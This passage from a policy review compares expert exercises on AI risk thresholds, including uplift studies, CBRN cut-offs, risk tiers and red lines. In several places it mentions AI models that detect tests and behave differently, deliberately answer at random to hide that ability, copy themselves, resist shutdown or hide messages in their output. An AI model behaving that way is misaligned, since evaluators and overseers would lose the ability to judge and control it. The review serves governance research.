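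The paper's acknowledgments list 32 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Risto Uuk, who led the survey on 27 safety measures. The paper states that participants "do not necessarily endorse" the recommendations. It reports no votes or dissents, so it is unclear whether a threshold in the final version had the support of everyone at the workshop or only of the authors.

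The November draft covered what malicious people could do with a capable model. The final version also covers harms that can occur without malice, such as discrimination and mass unemployment. Raman and colleagues explain that the most likely serious harms come from the combined effect of many AI systems in critical fields, and that workshop participants shared this view. But they also cite the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published three days after the online workshop, so the participants may have been only one reason for the change.

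The new definition of intolerable risk is very broad, covering severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". It doesn't specify who has to find the alteration unwelcome, and people often disagree about whether a change in norms is welcome.

Raman and colleagues tried to build a single classification of AI risks but gave up, partly because companies, users and governments understand the same risk differently. A company may see a chatbot's false statements as a threat to its brand, while a newspaper worries about public trust in information. The researchers concluded that each country or sector should apply its own attitude to risk, which is sensible but makes it harder to recommend one threshold for everybody.

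### Drawing the line early

Raman and colleagues think waiting for precise thresholds would be a mistake. Evidence on catastrophic AI risks is scarce, and much of the missing evidence would come from the disasters that thresholds are supposed to prevent. They therefore want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

To decide how early to set the threshold, they distinguish three sizes of increase in risk. The examples in the table come from different parts of their report.

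| Increase | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Detectable | People's plans become 10% better on one measure, such as accuracy |
| Substantial | The accuracy of people's plans rises by 25 percentage points |
| Severe | Non-experts reach the level of human experts |

They recommend setting thresholds at about the "substantial" level, to leave a margin of safety before the "severe" one. Tests can miss some of what a model can do, and users can get around most safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or by training the model further. They don't want thresholds at the "detectable" level, because a company that gets into trouble for any measurable effect has a reason to run insensitive tests.

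Raman and colleagues want some thresholds to apply regardless of any safeguards, because safeguards are so unreliable. Such thresholds would be red lines, yet the researchers write that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes".

They also leave unclear what a company should do after crossing one of their thresholds. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and hold that no benefit could justify them. But they also write that some thresholds should trigger only more risk management, not an immediate halt. One footnote places "substantial" increases at a level distinctly below intolerable. The most charitable reading is that the threshold is an early warning and the intolerable risk comes later. But then they shouldn't describe a model that has only just crossed the threshold as presenting an intolerable risk, as they do for CBRN weapons.

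### Compared with what?

To measure uplift, researchers need a base case, meaning what people can do without the model. In a typical uplift study, one group does a task with internet access and another does it with both internet access and the model. Experts then score the work of both groups. Raman and colleagues consider the internet a suitable base case for people with little training. For skilled people, they suggest specialist textbooks and technical documents that aren't available online.

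Companies can also compare a new model with models already on the market. Jackson and colleagues, the same five researchers and one more, found that most companies' frameworks do this. Raman and colleagues accept that the comparison can be useful for judging a particular release, but reject it as the only test because small increases add up. Suppose people with only the internet have a 5% chance of completing some dangerous task, each new model adds 10 percentage points, and the limit is an increase of 25 points. Each model would pass when compared with the one before it, but the third would raise the chance to 35%, which is 30 points above the chance with only the internet.

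| | Chance of success | Increase over previous model | Increase over internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet alone | 5% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 25% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Model 3 | 35% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Model 4 | 45% | 10 points | 40 points |

A company that compares each model with the previous one never reaches the limit, but Model 3 exceeds it if the company uses the internet as the baseline.

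One reasonable objection is that if Model 3 is already available, a competitor's equally capable model adds almost nothing to the danger, so forbidding only the second model would prevent few attacks. Raman and colleagues reply that a company can withdraw a closed model, one that people use only through the company's own servers, so regulators don't have to treat it as permanent. This reply works less well for open models, because once millions of people have downloaded one, the danger remains whatever happens to the next release. But a fixed base case would still have stopped the first dangerous open model, which is the most important one to stop.

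The internet isn't really fixed either, since it increasingly contains AI-written text and AI-powered search. Anthropic's October 2024 policy dealt with this by specifying the information available on the web around 2023. Koessler and colleagues had left open whether the base case should include competitors' models, and Raman and colleagues' argument seems a good reason not to rely on one that includes them.

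### The average or the upper end

An uplift study only estimates the true uplift. Raman and colleagues mention that a company could handle this by checking whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is.

Suppose the threshold is 25 points on a 100-point scale. A company recruits 20 people who use the model and 20 who don't. The people with the model score 18 points higher on average, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift is then

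18 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 18 ± 12.4,

which runs from 5.6 to 30.4. The model passes if the company looks at the average and fails if it looks at the upper end. With 100 people in each group and the same average, the interval would shrink to between 12.5 and 23.5, and the model would pass either way.

The two tests make different mistakes. With 20 people per group, a model with a true uplift of 30 points, which ought to fail, would pass the test of the average about 21% of the time but the upper-end test only about 0.3% of the time. However, the upper-end test would also fail a model with a true uplift of 18 points, which is below the threshold, about 80% of the time.

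Raman and colleagues don't choose between the tests in their main text, but in a footnote they recommend a larger study whenever the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This is close to testing the upper end of the interval and letting a company that fails run another study. It seems the better rule, because it rewards companies for running large studies. Under the test of the average, a company with a dangerous model is more likely to pass by luck if its study is small. But large studies are expensive, and even the eight-week laboratory trial described above had only 153 participants.

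### Thresholds for eight kinds of risk

The table paraphrases the thresholds that Raman and colleagues recommend. Where a row lists several, they are separate thresholds.

| Risk | Recommended thresholds |
| --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for information, planning and support in misusing such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks; it changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop; it makes attacks on previously unaffected targets more effective |
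| Model autonomy | The model can carry out open-ended research tasks critical to improving AI models; it can copy itself or steal its own weights; people can use it to develop offensive autonomous weapons; it substantially accelerates research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields |
| Persuasion and manipulation | AI-assisted methods outdo existing ones at extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for fraud; misinformation from the model causes immediate severe harm that could get worse as it spreads |
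| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | The model complies with requests for illegal toxic content; its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | The model's bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | AI systems can displace many jobs without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute |

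Only three of the eight risks have a numerical threshold. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing how often different groups get a good outcome, and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a sign of little disparity. If a bank's AI system approved 50% of one group's loan applications and 38% of another's, the ratio would be 0.76, just below that range. For most of the other risks, they let whoever adopts the threshold set the level. One example is a model that speeds up AI development "by y%", with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control of AI.

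Some of the thresholds would also apply to useful models. One is substantially accelerating research, which is one of the main things people want from AI, so an assistant that greatly sped up robotics researchers' work could count as an intolerable risk. Another is complying with requests for illegal content, which is clearly bad, but the wording doesn't specify how often a model has to comply, and almost any model might do so once if enough people tried hard enough.

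The threshold for deception is preliminary. A model that recognises tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. Raman and colleagues therefore propose that, without strong evidence that the model is safe, a company should stop scaling it up if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They don't specify how many questions to ask. A model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of scoring 60% or more on 20 questions, but only about a 3% chance on 100. They also point out a more serious problem, that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random and stay at 50% indefinitely.

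The other thresholds rely heavily on words such as "substantially" and "sufficient". In their January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues criticised companies for relying on "meaningful", "material" and "significant", because anyone can stretch such terms. The same criticism applies to the Berkeley thresholds. Jackson and colleagues also objected to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other, and preferred probabilities.

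They tried to do better with one of the cyberattack thresholds, which concerns models that change attackers' methods faster than defences develop. They proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables that influence it. For phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords, for example), the variables include how well the AI writes and how good the email filters are. The network would use these to calculate the probability that an employee opens a malicious message.

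Figures they cite from one experiment show why both sides matter. Automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, but an AI model also detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If everyone used a filter that good, 2.75% of the AI-written messages would get through, and the share that led to a click would be about

2.75% × 54% ≈ 1.5%.

This calculation is rough because attackers would adapt, but it suggests that AI could make phishing much more or much less successful, depending on how many people use the filter. Testing the model's writing wouldn't show which would happen. Jackson and colleagues concede that their version of the threshold retains some of the weaknesses they found in companies' thresholds. They give no probability at which the risk becomes intolerable, and acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into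 probabilities.

### A number for CBRN weapons

In their CBRN case study, Raman and colleagues come closest to saying where a threshold should fall. They recommend uplift studies, in which experts rate participants' written plans for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. They avoid estimating the risk of an attack directly because such estimates are so contested. One study they cite estimated that accidental laboratory releases cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed even that range.

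A company should regard a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes non-experts at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

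For example, if non-experts score 30 and experts 70, a model that raises non-experts to 50 crosses the last threshold with a gain of only 20 points. If non-experts score 60 and experts 76, closing half the gap is a gain of 8 points, which is too small to count.

These cut-offs are far more specific than anything in the surveys, but Raman and colleagues don't derive them from a level of acceptable harm. They call the cut-offs provisional and equate the 25 points with Anthropic's "yellow line", an early-warning level that the company used in its own tests. They are stricter than Anthropic because they treat that level as intolerable, whereas Anthropic's "red line" was the point at which non-experts reach expert level. It is still odd that they took their main number from a company, given that they argue against leaving thresholds to companies.

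Whether 25 points is cautious depends on how often people attempt attacks. If one group tries every ten years with a 5% chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.5%. A model that added 24 points to the group's chance of success would raise the yearly chance to 2.9%, almost six times as much, without crossing the threshold. If a group tried only once in a thousand years, the same model would add 0.024 percentage points to the yearly chance. Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds to combine likelihood and severity, but their cut-offs include neither the number of attempts nor the number of deaths.

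The cut-offs also differ a lot in strictness. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, each with a 20% chance of success, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.16% of the time. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 45%, the overall figure rises to 0.36%. A company that tested that stage would find a 25-point increase and have to treat the model as intolerable, while one that measured the whole attack would find a 0.2-point increase and could continue. The wording favours testing each stage, which is safer, but a company that wanted to release its model would have an incentive to use the overall figure.

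### Why misinformation is different

Raman and colleagues included a case study on misinformation partly as a contrast. They use the term for false information that a model produces without anyone intending to deceive, such as an invented fact. The danger depends on the use, for example whether the model is helping with a novel or giving medical advice, so testing the model alone can't show how large the risk is.

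They want to combine two estimates. One is how often the model is wrong and whether its confidence is justified (statements it makes with 90% confidence should be true about 90% of the time). The other is how much damage a false statement would do, which depends on the setting, how far the statement spreads and whether the harm is reversible. If uncertainty and risk are both high, they would ban the model from sensitive uses but not necessarily stop its development.

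The required level would vary between sectors. They mention a common standard for medical devices, 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A company could meet this standard with 59 correct answers in a row from its model, because a model that is right only 95% of the time would do that less than 5% of the time. For emergency injectors, they cite a limit of one failure in 100,000, though they also give this as 99.99% reliability, which would be one in 10,000. Demonstrating one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take nearly 300,000 correct answers in a row.

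The threshold itself is less practical. It covers misinformation "causing immediate severe harms", such as false claims about vaccines during a pandemic, so nobody can be sure a model has crossed it until people have been harmed. This conflicts with the researchers' own principle that thresholds should prevent intolerable harm. The thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic disruption have much the same problem.

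Raman and colleagues also wonder whether it is already too late to set a threshold for misinformation. They suspect that people would have called the current level of misinformation unacceptable a decade ago but have since grown used to it on social media. If that is right, asking people what they would tolerate may mostly show what they are used to.

### A broad or a narrow scope

The case for including such harms is that they are happening now. Raman and colleagues fear that a focus on spectacular future attacks would distract from current damage and let companies avoid responsibility for it. Many small harms can also add up to a severe one. If an AI system wrongly rejects a few loan applicants at each of a thousand banks, a whole group may lose access to credit even though no single decision looks catastrophic.

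The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends a narrower scope in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It argues that many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and that their frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which ordinary risk management may not handle adequately. Companies' obvious interest in keeping the list short doesn't make this argument wrong.

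The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought thresholds were more effective against weapons than against bias. Thresholds also work best when stopping one model would prevent most of the harm. This is plausible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but much less so for unemployment, which depends on thousands of employers and on government policy. Under the Berkeley threshold, the same AI system could be tolerable in a country with a basic income and intolerable in a neighbouring country without one.

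The broad scope covers the right harms, but thresholds for individual models are probably a poor way to address some of them. Raman and colleagues seem to partly agree, since they expect harms like misinformation to lead to restrictions on particular uses rather than a halt in development. Laws on lending, medicine or employment could impose such restrictions without anyone having to call the model itself intolerable.

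### Early limits and the models of 2025

Even for weapons, people disagree about how soon to set limits. The argument for setting them early is strongest if the possible harm has no known upper bound. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by MIRI, a research institute that focuses on catastrophic risks from AI, compares developing AI with building a bridge. A bridge may collapse but won't kill a billion people, and its builders can estimate the worst outcome reasonably well. Developers of frontier AI can only guess at a model's properties beforehand. Not knowing how bad the worst outcome could be supports a wide margin of safety, but it also casts doubt on whether any particular margin, such as 25 points, is cautious enough.

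The argument for waiting is that a limit based on poor measurements will block some harmless models, and people may stop taking it seriously after several false alarms. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* takes a middle position, treating capability thresholds as a compromise for now. But better measurement may not lead to firmer limits. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

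Regulators can relax an early limit if it proves too strict, but nobody can undo the release of an open model. That seems to justify accepting some false alarms for dangers such as biological weapons. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since defenders can often fix software faster than governments can prepare for a new pathogen. Raman and colleagues make a similar distinction and suggest drawing a firm line earlier for CBRN weapons.

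By mid-2025, the Berkeley researchers believed there was little time left. On 16 June, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the newest models were close to companies' own thresholds. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger security measures, after reporting a substantially increased risk in some steps in acquiring biological weapons. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and that an update within months might reach the actual threshold.

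Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had chosen the threshold and would decide whether a model had crossed it. They pointed out that makers of food and medicines aren't allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check compliance, and wanted plans for a breach to include refusing to release the model.

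The examples support the demand for outside checks better than the demand for refusal. Both companies noticed the rising risk and added safeguards, roughly in line with their frameworks, but outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' own reports. Companies usually respond to a model reaching a capability threshold with safeguards rather than a halt, so a model can be close to the threshold and still be far from a risk that nobody should accept.

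The Berkeley thresholds could have helped to judge this, because they were stricter than Anthropic's and applied to any single stage of an attack. A substantially increased risk in parts of the process seems like the kind of result they were meant to identify. But Newman and colleagues didn't apply the 25-point cut-off to Claude Opus 4 or name any model that should not have been released.

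## Expert meetings in Oxford, Paris and London

The Berkeley researchers did not derive their 25-point cut-off from a level of acceptable harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, looked at how a company could set one that way. It invited experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a "gold standard" for sorting AI systems by risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) presents the results.

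A risk tier is a band of expected harm that comes with a fixed set of safeguards, and the thresholds are the borders between tiers. There might be four tiers, called "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". A company would assign a system to a tier before training it, then reassess it during training, after training and after release. A released system can move up a tier without changing, for instance because somebody discovers a new way around its safeguards.

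### Numbers first, capabilities last

Caputo and colleagues want numerical tiers where the risk can be modeled. Where the error bars would be too wide, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. They would define tiers by capability only where scenarios fail too. This is nearly the reverse of current practice, since Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI companies mostly state their limits as capability thresholds.

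They object that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. But they expect these tests to remain the baseline for judging risk, so in practice their position may be closer than it seems to that of Koessler and colleagues, who want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

To show what numerical tiers might look like, they suggest that an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively might both be unacceptable. If the line between acceptable and unacceptable is a fixed amount of expected harm, these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. At 17 times, a 5% chance of the serious harm is as bad as an 85% chance of the insignificant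 one, and at 95 times, a 1% chance is as bad as a 95% chance. This range seems far too low if "serious" means many deaths. The example would also rule out a system merely because it was almost certain to cause a relatively insignificant harm.

These oddities don't matter much because the figures only illustrate the format, but the memo contains no other cut-offs. Caputo and colleagues write that the right cut-offs depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and that nobody has settled how society should decide. They suggest surveying the people affected or inferring their tolerance from the risks they already take. The OECD's experts had been neutral about the second idea.

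To set scenario tiers, a company would pick a few representative disasters. Each complete scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. For loss of control, the full scenario might be a system that copies itself to outside computers, pays for them and resists attempts to shut it down. A system that only managed the copying would fall into a lower tier. This works if the company can observe the steps in a test. The memo also gives damage to the information environment as an example of a risk that is hard to quantify. In that case, the early steps may only be visible once the damage has begun.

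### Is cybersecurity ready for numbers?

Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical tiers because records of past attacks provide a baseline and existing reporting systems would pick up many new ones. They also expect small harms to come before large ones, because AI will break into weak systems before well-defended ones.

Later work suggests that even this case is difficult. When Anterola and colleagues tried to express companies' cyber thresholds as expected harm, they had to start from an estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year worldwide (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any number, so the Oxford scheme would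 require scenarios for biology.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop at which 22 experts raised two more problems. First, databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to exploit them, and attacks without AI, which serve as the baseline, will become harder to find. Second, a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so many current estimates may be lower bounds.

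A lower bound can put a system in the wrong tier. Suppose the "unacceptable" tier begins at a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and a company has modelled three independent routes to it, each with a 0.3% chance. The total is about 0.9%, so the system stays below that tier. A fourth route of the same size, which nobody thought of, would bring the total to about 1.2%.

The workshop's organisers recommend using several risk models and comparing the results. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but the same safeguard helps most in both, the organisers count that as a good sign. This is useful for choosing safeguards, but a risk tier depends on the amount of harm, and the models' estimates of that still differ.

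### Safety buffers

Because measurements are uncertain, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer at each border between tiers, so that a borderline system goes into the higher tier. The size of the buffer should match the likely measurement error and increase in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage.

Suppose the "dangerous" tier begins at a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster and the "unacceptable" tier at 1%. With a twofold buffer at the lower border and a tenfold buffer at the upper one, a system counts as dangerous once its estimated yearly risk reaches 0.05% and as unacceptable once it reaches 0.1%.

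Real errors may be much larger than tenfold. In the survey of biological risk by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. A 200-fold buffer would move the upper border down to 0.005%, below the lower one, so every "dangerous" system would already count as "unacceptable". Buffers as large as the error could therefore eliminate the middle tiers, at least in biology. But they would give companies a good reason to fund better measurements, since a smaller error would allow a smaller buffer.

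### A risk budget or mandatory safeguards

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose safeguards once a system is in a tier. Under a risk budget, the company picks any measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Alternatively, a regulator decides which measures each tier requires, whatever they cost.

Their example for the budget is a measure that makes a model give 10% less harmful help and costs $500,000, both arbitrary numbers. Suppose that the risk falls in proportion, that a system starts with a 2% yearly chance of serious harm, and that the limit is 1%. The company would need seven such measures:

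2% × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96%,

at a cost of $3.5 million. If an engineer found a cheaper measure that worked as well, the company could switch to it, so the budget rewards invention. With a fixed list, the company would have to buy what was on the list.

However, the calculation assumes that the seven measures work independently. If a single cleverly worded prompt defeats all of them, the company has spent $3.5 million for very little protection. Caputo and colleagues think mandatory measures may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They would consider making some measures mandatory in any case, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. They leave the choice open and call it partly political. Since nobody can yet measure the 10% reliably, the case for mandatory measures seems stronger for now.

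Attackers can currently remove or get around most safeguards, so an extremely capable system might stay in the unacceptable tier whatever the company did. Caputo and colleagues write that the company shouldn't deploy the system in that case.

### How to count benefits

Refusing to release a system also deprives people of its benefits. Caputo and colleagues think risk managers should eventually take this loss into account. One option is to assign the system to a tier based on its risks alone, then ask whether its benefits justify using fewer safeguards or releasing it even if it is high-risk.

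They don't know how to compare a system's benefits with its harms. It is hard to predict how much a particular system would help cure cancer, and harder to weigh economic growth or less loneliness against deaths in a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they want the gold standard to focus on harm.

Benefits still enter the decision, because they also affect where people want the cut-offs. Raman and colleagues held that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. This is compatible with weighing benefits only if the "unacceptable" tier begins at a level that already takes them into account.

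The memo does not list participants or record any votes. It reports a consensus on one point, that the current mix of corporate, government and third-party oversight is "likely suboptimal". People could agree with this whether they want more rules or fewer.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

The question of whether AI can have numerical limits at all had come up in Paris a few months earlier. On 7 February 2025, shortly before the summit there, the OECD held a two-hour session on thresholds with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of frontier AI. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, lists nine panellists from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, the UK institute, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, an aerospace department, and two organisations that work on assessing AI, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence. The first panel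 had five speakers and lasted 45 minutes.

The organisers' summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, describes an argument about copying the nuclear and aviation industries. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain treats a risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Participants in Paris doubted that frontier AI could have limits like these. The systems are new, keep changing and can be used for almost anything, and there is little data on past incidents.

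Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. This is a good answer to the first part of the objection, because regulators needn't wait for a long record of accidents. But progress on assessing nuclear risk was slow, and AI companies release new models every few months. Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, and the first large study to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in such a complex system, the American *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in 1975.

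The reply doesn't address the wide range of uses of frontier AI. A reactor has one purpose, and engineers can list most of the ways its core could melt, estimate the chance of each step leading to a meltdown, and combine the results. Nobody can write such a list for a system that writes software, advises patients and answers questions about chemistry. The nuclear precedent therefore supports discussing limits early, but gives little reason to expect precise ones soon.

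Participants also pointed out that a probability can hide a value judgement. Oxford's numerical tiers could do this more easily than its scenarios, because a scenario describes the harm that people would have to accept.

### The warning against groupthink

The organisers note, under the heading "An emerging consensus", that companies' safety policies cover much the same dangers, often CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy. This agreement covers what to test for, but not how much of each danger is too much. Some participants warned against using the same standard for all three, because cybercrime is well documented while autonomy is a newer concern.

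Participants also warned against groupthink. What people consider most urgent depends on their expertise and on what they can influence. If every company copies the same list, they may all fail to test for a danger it omits. Participants wanted companies to check the list regularly against a broad range of possible harms. The warning also applies to this session, where three of the nine panellists worked for AI developers or their industry body.

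### Eighteen red lines in London

The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, met in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, organised it. *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (The Future Society, 2026) reports that about 140 people attended and that 76 of them, from 16 countries, joined a closed session on red lines. They included staff of frontier AI companies, government safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO.

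Participants worked in groups, each with a facilitator. They named risks that nobody should ever permit, then discussed how to define and enforce a red line against each. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the text with the help of deliberAIde, a software platform. The Future Society's report on the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists 18 red lines in seven areas. The table paraphrases one or two from each area.

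| Area | Red line discussed | Difficulty or dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation and children's safety | No release of systems that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachment on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy | What counts as "material" manipulation; whether strict bans would violate children's rights |
| Loss of control | No AI that updates its own weights in real time | AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit may look arbitrary |
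| Cyberattacks | No release of models that can hide secret messages in their output; strict limits on access to sensitive data | None listed |
| CBRN weapons | No answers that can help malicious people develop such weapons | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | Countries that adopt AI slowly may pay an economic price |
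| Military use | No attacks on people without meaningful human control; no AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself | A human may simply approve whatever the AI suggests |
| Human rights and justice | No AI that decides criminal sentences | Companies may cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision |

None of the 18 red lines contains a number, but some are clear without one. A ban on AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself sets a clear limit, as does a ban on AI handing down criminal sentences, because each forbids a particular use outright. A government could enforce these bans without measuring how capable a model is.

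Red lines on capabilities are harder to place. Almost any persuasive writer changes some beliefs, so a ban on highly persuasive systems requires someone to decide how many beliefs a system may change, by how much and in how many people. The ban on help with CBRN weapons is too broad if read literally, because it covers any fact in a chemistry textbook that a terrorist could use. Unlike the Berkeley thresholds, it doesn't depend on whether the model adds anything to existing sources.

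Participants named AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk, but the two red lines in the cyber section concern secret messages and access to data. A model that could break into a power grid without sending hidden messages would cross neither. The separate rule against AI control of critical infrastructure would cover it only indirectly.

Participants disagreed most clearly about children and international law. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others feared that broad restrictions would limit free expression or leave children unprepared for a world full of AI. Several wanted to address weapons through existing UN talks, but some doubted that those talks could succeed with so many non-democratic states involved.

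### What "notable support" can mean

The Future Society warns that the red lines "do not represent full consensus" and describes them as ideas that gathered "notable support". That phrase could mean that six members of a ten-person group liked a ban, which would be only 8% of the 76 people in the session, or that 60 people across several groups did. The Future Society had transcripts but published no counts. Even a count of speakers would have missed people who disagreed but kept quiet.

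The report uses stronger words for a few points, describing "strong consensus" on compulsory third-party tests before release and on a technical scheme in which companies make records about their models that they can't secretly change later. Agreement on testing is easy to believe, because the OECD's experts also strongly favoured outside verification. Agreement on the technical scheme is more surprising in a group of diplomats, lawyers, campaigners and engineers, and it would help to know how many of them had a view on it.

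The choice of participants and the wording of the question also matter. *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), an announcement on the OECD's website, says that people come to the Roundtable because they believe better AI governance is "needed, urgent, and feasible". The Future Society had co-launched a campaign for international red lines that September, and participants in the session were asked which AI risks should never be permitted, not whether red lines were a good idea. The report still says the discussions underscore a "growing global consensus" on certain unacceptable uses and capabilities, which is a broad claim to base on 76 invited experts.

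Summaries like these are much better evidence of why people held a view than of how many held it. In a meeting, one person can answer another's objection, as happened with the nuclear comparison in Paris. A questionnaire would have recorded the objection only if its designers had thought of it, and would probably have missed the reply. Anonymity lets company employees speak more freely, but it also prevents readers from learning whether those employees were the ones who objected. Readers often can't tell whether "participants" means two people or fifty.

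Interviews can record people's reasons and still show how opinion divides. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about red lines for AI that does research by itself, and charts the answers by type of employer. The researchers were divided. One, who had worked at a frontier lab, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. The London participants struggled with the same problem when they discussed self-improving AI, but their report doesn't show how many of them thought it could be solved.

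The campaign for red lines continued in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, at an invitation-only event beside that year's AI summit. AI Safety Connect, one of the hosts, announced a workshop with the same title as the London report and speakers from the Danish and Brazilian foreign ministries and the Japanese and Singaporean governments. They were to look for where countries' red lines already overlapped. The French research centre CeSIA, which helped organise the workshop, mentioned it the following week in its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, but didn't name any red lines the participants had proposed.

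## How independent the exercises are of one another

Several of these exercises reached similar conclusions. For example, participants tended to favor involving outsiders in setting thresholds and using training compute to pick out models for closer study. This agreement would be strong evidence if separate groups had reached it independently, but it is much weaker because the exercises overlapped considerably in who took part and which documents they worked from.

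### Where the exercises agree

The table leaves out the Paris and London meetings, whose organisers mostly summarised discussions instead of collecting answers to these questions. The entries for Berkeley and Oxford are the authors' recommendations, because neither group published votes.

| Exercise | Numerical risk limits | Use of compute | Who sets thresholds | After a breach | Which risks count |
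| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 survey of lab practices | Labs should say how much risk they will take | Register large training runs | Not asked | Pause if capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" | Not asked |
| Survey of 27 measures | Not asked | Rated registration of large training runs | A third party (assumed) | Immediate halt (assumed) | Thresholds rated best for weapons and critical sectors |
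| OECD survey | Mild support for numbers | Flag models for scrutiny | Panel of stakeholders | Scrutiny or safeguards; a pause for red lines | Not asked |
| OECD consultation | 13 of 45 suggested risk thresholds | Alongside other thresholds | Not asked | Monitoring, liability | Not asked |
| Berkeley report | For three of eight risks | First filter | Many stakeholders together | Unclear | Eight, including discrimination and job losses |
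| Oxford memo | Yes, where risk can be modelled | Help forecast a system's tier before training | Governments and the public | Safeguards; no release if they fall short | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Delphi study | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 24, with weapons and dangerous capabilities among the worst |

Four exercises favoured giving someone other than the companies a role in setting thresholds, but only the OECD survey measured opinion on this. Uuk and colleagues specified a third party in the measure they listed, so participants couldn't choose anyone else. In the Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues argue that public deliberation and governments should decide how much risk to accept, but they don't say how many of the experts at their meeting agreed.

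The agreement on compute is also weaker than it appears. Raman and colleagues call compute the common initial metric for identifying models that need oversight, but they are describing existing rules rather than reporting a finding from their workshops. Caputo and colleagues would use compute, along with data and model design, to forecast a system's capabilities before training, but they warn that reasoning models make such forecasts harder.

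### The same people

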